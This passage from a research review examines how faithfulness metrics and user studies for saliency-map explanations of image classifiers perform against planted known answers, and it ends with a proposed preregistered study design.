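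Researchers have since turned the randomisation tests into metrics that give higher scores to maps that change. Stassin and colleagues found that these metrics ranked random noise well, because every run produces new noise, so the map always changes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on satellite images, mentions the same weakness.

### How metrics do when the right map is known

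Planting a feature in the data does not guarantee that a network uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images while ignoring the objects in the centre. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand instead of training them. Their main network has 17 layers and finds the most common colour among several patches by counting pixels. Every pixel in the patches matters equally, so the correct saliency map is known from the design.

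They built two versions of this network. One ignores any colour it was not designed for, while the other responds to such colours unpredictably, as a trained network might respond to a grey square in a photograph. They then ranked saliency algorithms by how well their maps matched the correct map and correlated this ranking with the rankings from three metrics, including Sensitivity-N, which is closely related to faithfulness correlation.

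| Metric | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The comparison includes too few algorithms to rank the three metrics reliably. But all three did worse when the network's response to unfamiliar colours was unpredictable, and nothing else about the network had changed. Correlations between metrics could not have distinguished this fault from a real difference in faithfulness.

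Other researchers keep the trained network and try to design images that it can classify only by using a known feature. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class. The networks were right about 99 percent of the time, so they must have used the shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues used several metrics to score maps from ten algorithms, then correlated the scores with the maps' similarity to the known shapes.

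Average Drop, a widely used metric, had the lowest correlation. It dims each pixel according to its saliency score and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that marks every pixel as fully salient gets the best score because nothing is dimmed. On ImageNet photographs, a nearly uniform map with a value of 0.5 scored about as well as real maps on both Average Drop and a composite metric designed to catch such maps. ROAD correctly gave this map a low score.

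ARCC had the highest correlation. It is a new metric that combines ROAD with conciseness and with a test of whether the map stays the same after the image is masked. But many of the shapes were small, which gave an advantage to any metric that rewards conciseness. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with a different standard for the right map, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes how FunnyBirds measures the importance of each part of a bird, such as the beak or wings. A program removes one part, fills the gap with the background behind it, and records the change in the network's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on similar pictures. This solves much of the problem with fills, but not the problem of redundancy. If the beak and the wings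 are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one changes nothing, and both appear unimportant. Also, the known answers come from removing parts of an image, so a metric that does the same may agree with them partly because it shares their method.

*ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula that returns the share of the object's pixels still visible. The correct map is therefore known exactly, and it gives equal weight to every pixel of the object. However, this test cannot include Grad-CAM, which needs a network. The formula's output also doesn't depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, so a metric could pass this test and fail on a real classifier.

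Control maps are easier to use with ordinary classifiers, but the results are less conclusive. Stassin and colleagues found no faithfulness metric that ranked their three dummy maps (noise, edges and a central blob) badly on every network and dataset. It is worrying when a metric fails to rank noise badly, but the blob is a weaker test because it may cover much of what the classifier used.

A related approach does not require knowing the correct map. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, which tests metrics by adding noise to the image or the network's weights. A good metric should hardly react to slight noise, but should react strongly when the noise changes the classifier's answer. MetaQuantus summarises how well a metric does both in a score from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, deletion scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation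 0.48.

One component of the score records how often an algorithm keeps its rank after a little noise is added. The ImageNet test had three algorithms, so random rankings would leave a rank unchanged a third of the time. Deletion kept 71 to 72 percent of the ranks, but faithfulness correlation kept only 33 to 34 percent, no better than chance. Entropy kept all of them, although it doesn't use the classifier. Hedström and colleagues accordingly describe MetaQuantus as a test of reliability, not validity.

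### Users who see the wrong map

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, gave some people maps known to be poor. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, in most groups with the help of a model's prediction. Some groups also saw a map from that model, a map from another model that had learned to use the background, or a random map that avoided the face. All of these groups saw the same predictions.

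| Participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the other model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The errors with the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, although the study had a 93 percent chance of detecting a difference of one year. The task seems to be the reason, because someone who learns that the model relied on the wrinkles around the eyes still doesn't know whether its age estimate is too high or too low. Giving the same information in words would probably not have helped either. It is also uncertain how faithful the model's own maps were, since they came from Integrated Gradients and the model had not been built to rely on features known in advance.

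The ratings are more troubling because participants gave an average of 4.71 out of 7 to maps that ignored the face. The question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so some people may have answered only the easier part. Each participant saw only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with, but most satisfaction studies with separate groups have the same weakness.

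In the husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people but the control maps did not, which shows that a prediction task can detect when a map helps. No map helped with the fox photographs, and either the task or the maps could be at fault, because none of the eight groups was told a rule in words. Nobody knew the fox classifier's rule, so adding such a group would require a rule that researchers have planted in the classifier.

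*Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) suggests that many user studies could be finding no effect because their measures are insensitive, such as multiple-choice questions that people can answer by luck. Giving one group the rule would test this directly.

### What planted answers leave open

An ordinary classifier may combine fur, ears and background in ways that cannot be reproduced with a small blue square. Zhang and colleagues admit that their hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one, and Domeniconi and colleagues say that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. A metric that works when all the evidence is in one place may fail when the evidence is spread across the image.

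The correct map is also uncertain, because a classifier that needs the colour of a square could read it from a few pixels in one corner. Checking whether a map marks the correct shape is therefore safer than comparing it with the answer pixel by pixel. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) creates a reference map by deleting all saliency outside the region that contains the disease. Such a map is perfectly plausible, but its faithfulness is unknown.

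Passing an easy test proves little. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, 98 percent of participants answered correctly when a very clear heatmap showed which object the model was focusing on. This shows they understood the question, but it doesn't show that their answers could distinguish between two decent maps. A researcher can make the test harder in steps by moving a quarter, then half, of the map's total score from the square to the circle. Scores on a measure of faithfulness should get steadily worse, and the smallest step the measure detects shows how small a difference between maps it can reliably pick up.

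### A study that combines the controls with the matrix

Planted answers also provide a measure of faithfulness that shares no procedure with the metrics or the users' judgments, which the correlations lacked. If the researcher knows which cue a classifier uses, the share of a map's total score that falls on that cue can serve as a known-answer score. The following study would add this score to the crossed design with three traits (faithfulness, plausibility and conciseness) and three methods (computed score, user task and user rating).

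| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Cues in every photograph | An animal (cat or dog), a square and a circle (each blue or orange) |
| Classifiers | Six, two for each cue |
| Maps for the matrix | 240, from ten algorithms with 24 photographs each |
| Controls | 72 further photographs with the right map, a decoy, random noise, an edge map, a sentence or nothing |
| Participants | 720, with 60 answers each |

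The animal is one of the cues because faithfulness and plausibility would otherwise always conflict. Each cue has two classifiers, only one of which also trains on photographs with missing cues. If a metric fails only on the other classifier, the failure is probably because such photographs are unfamiliar to it.

In the faithfulness task, participants know that a cat, a blue square and a blue circle each stand for A, and that the classifier uses only one cue. In every photograph, one cue disagrees with the other two. The disagreeing cue is the one the classifier uses in half of the photographs, and each of the other two in a quarter. Someone without a map is therefore right 50 percent of the time on average, even if they always go by the animal or always side with the majority. Participants get no feedback, so those who see decoys cannot learn to distrust them.

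Twenty people judge each of the 240 maps on each of the six user measures, which takes 28,800 answers. The six control groups for the faithfulness task and the faithfulness ratings of the control maps add 14,400. Each participant answers only one type of question, which prevents halo effects between traits. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), 60 trials with instructions took about an hour. At that pace and the rate Kares and colleagues paid, the participants would cost about £8,640.

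To measure reliability, the researcher splits the 20 people who judged each map into two groups of ten and correlates the groups' averages across maps. Some participants also return after two weeks and judge the same maps again. The researcher computes the metrics with three fills and runs algorithms that use random sampling, such as LIME, twice. The task will be more reliable if the maps differ more. If people are right 70 percent of the time on average and the maps' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 20 answers has a reliability of about 0.89. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 0.50.

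The controls need fewer people because the expected differences are large. Each control group for the task has 24 people. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two group means has a standard error of about 4 points, while the right map should raise scores by nearly 50 points compared with no map. The study is mainly about single maps. Its ten algorithms are too few for a firm ranking, since a correlation across them must reach about 0.63 to be significant.

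The researchers should register these predictions before collecting any data:

1. People who read the sentence predict at least 90 percent of the answers. If they manage less than 75 percent, the researchers discard the task.
2. Every faithfulness metric gives the right map a better score than the decoy, random and edge maps, for both kinds of classifier. People with the right map predict at least 15 points more of the answers than people with any of the wrong maps.
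3. The known-answer score correlates more strongly with the computed score and the user task for faithfulness than with any measure of plausibility or conciseness. This test uses only the 160 maps of classifiers that rely on a shape, because for the others the known-answer score is the same as a localisation score.
4. Ratings of faithfulness follow plausibility. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people will give higher ratings to maps that mark the animal, even when the classifier used a shape.

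The registration should also specify the fills, the treatment of negative saliency scores and the rules for excluding participants. The regression used by Chu and colleagues, with a separate baseline for each participant and each image, is a good example for the analysis to follow. The researchers should look at the sentence group first, because if those participants fail, the scores from the faithfulness task should be left out of the matrix.
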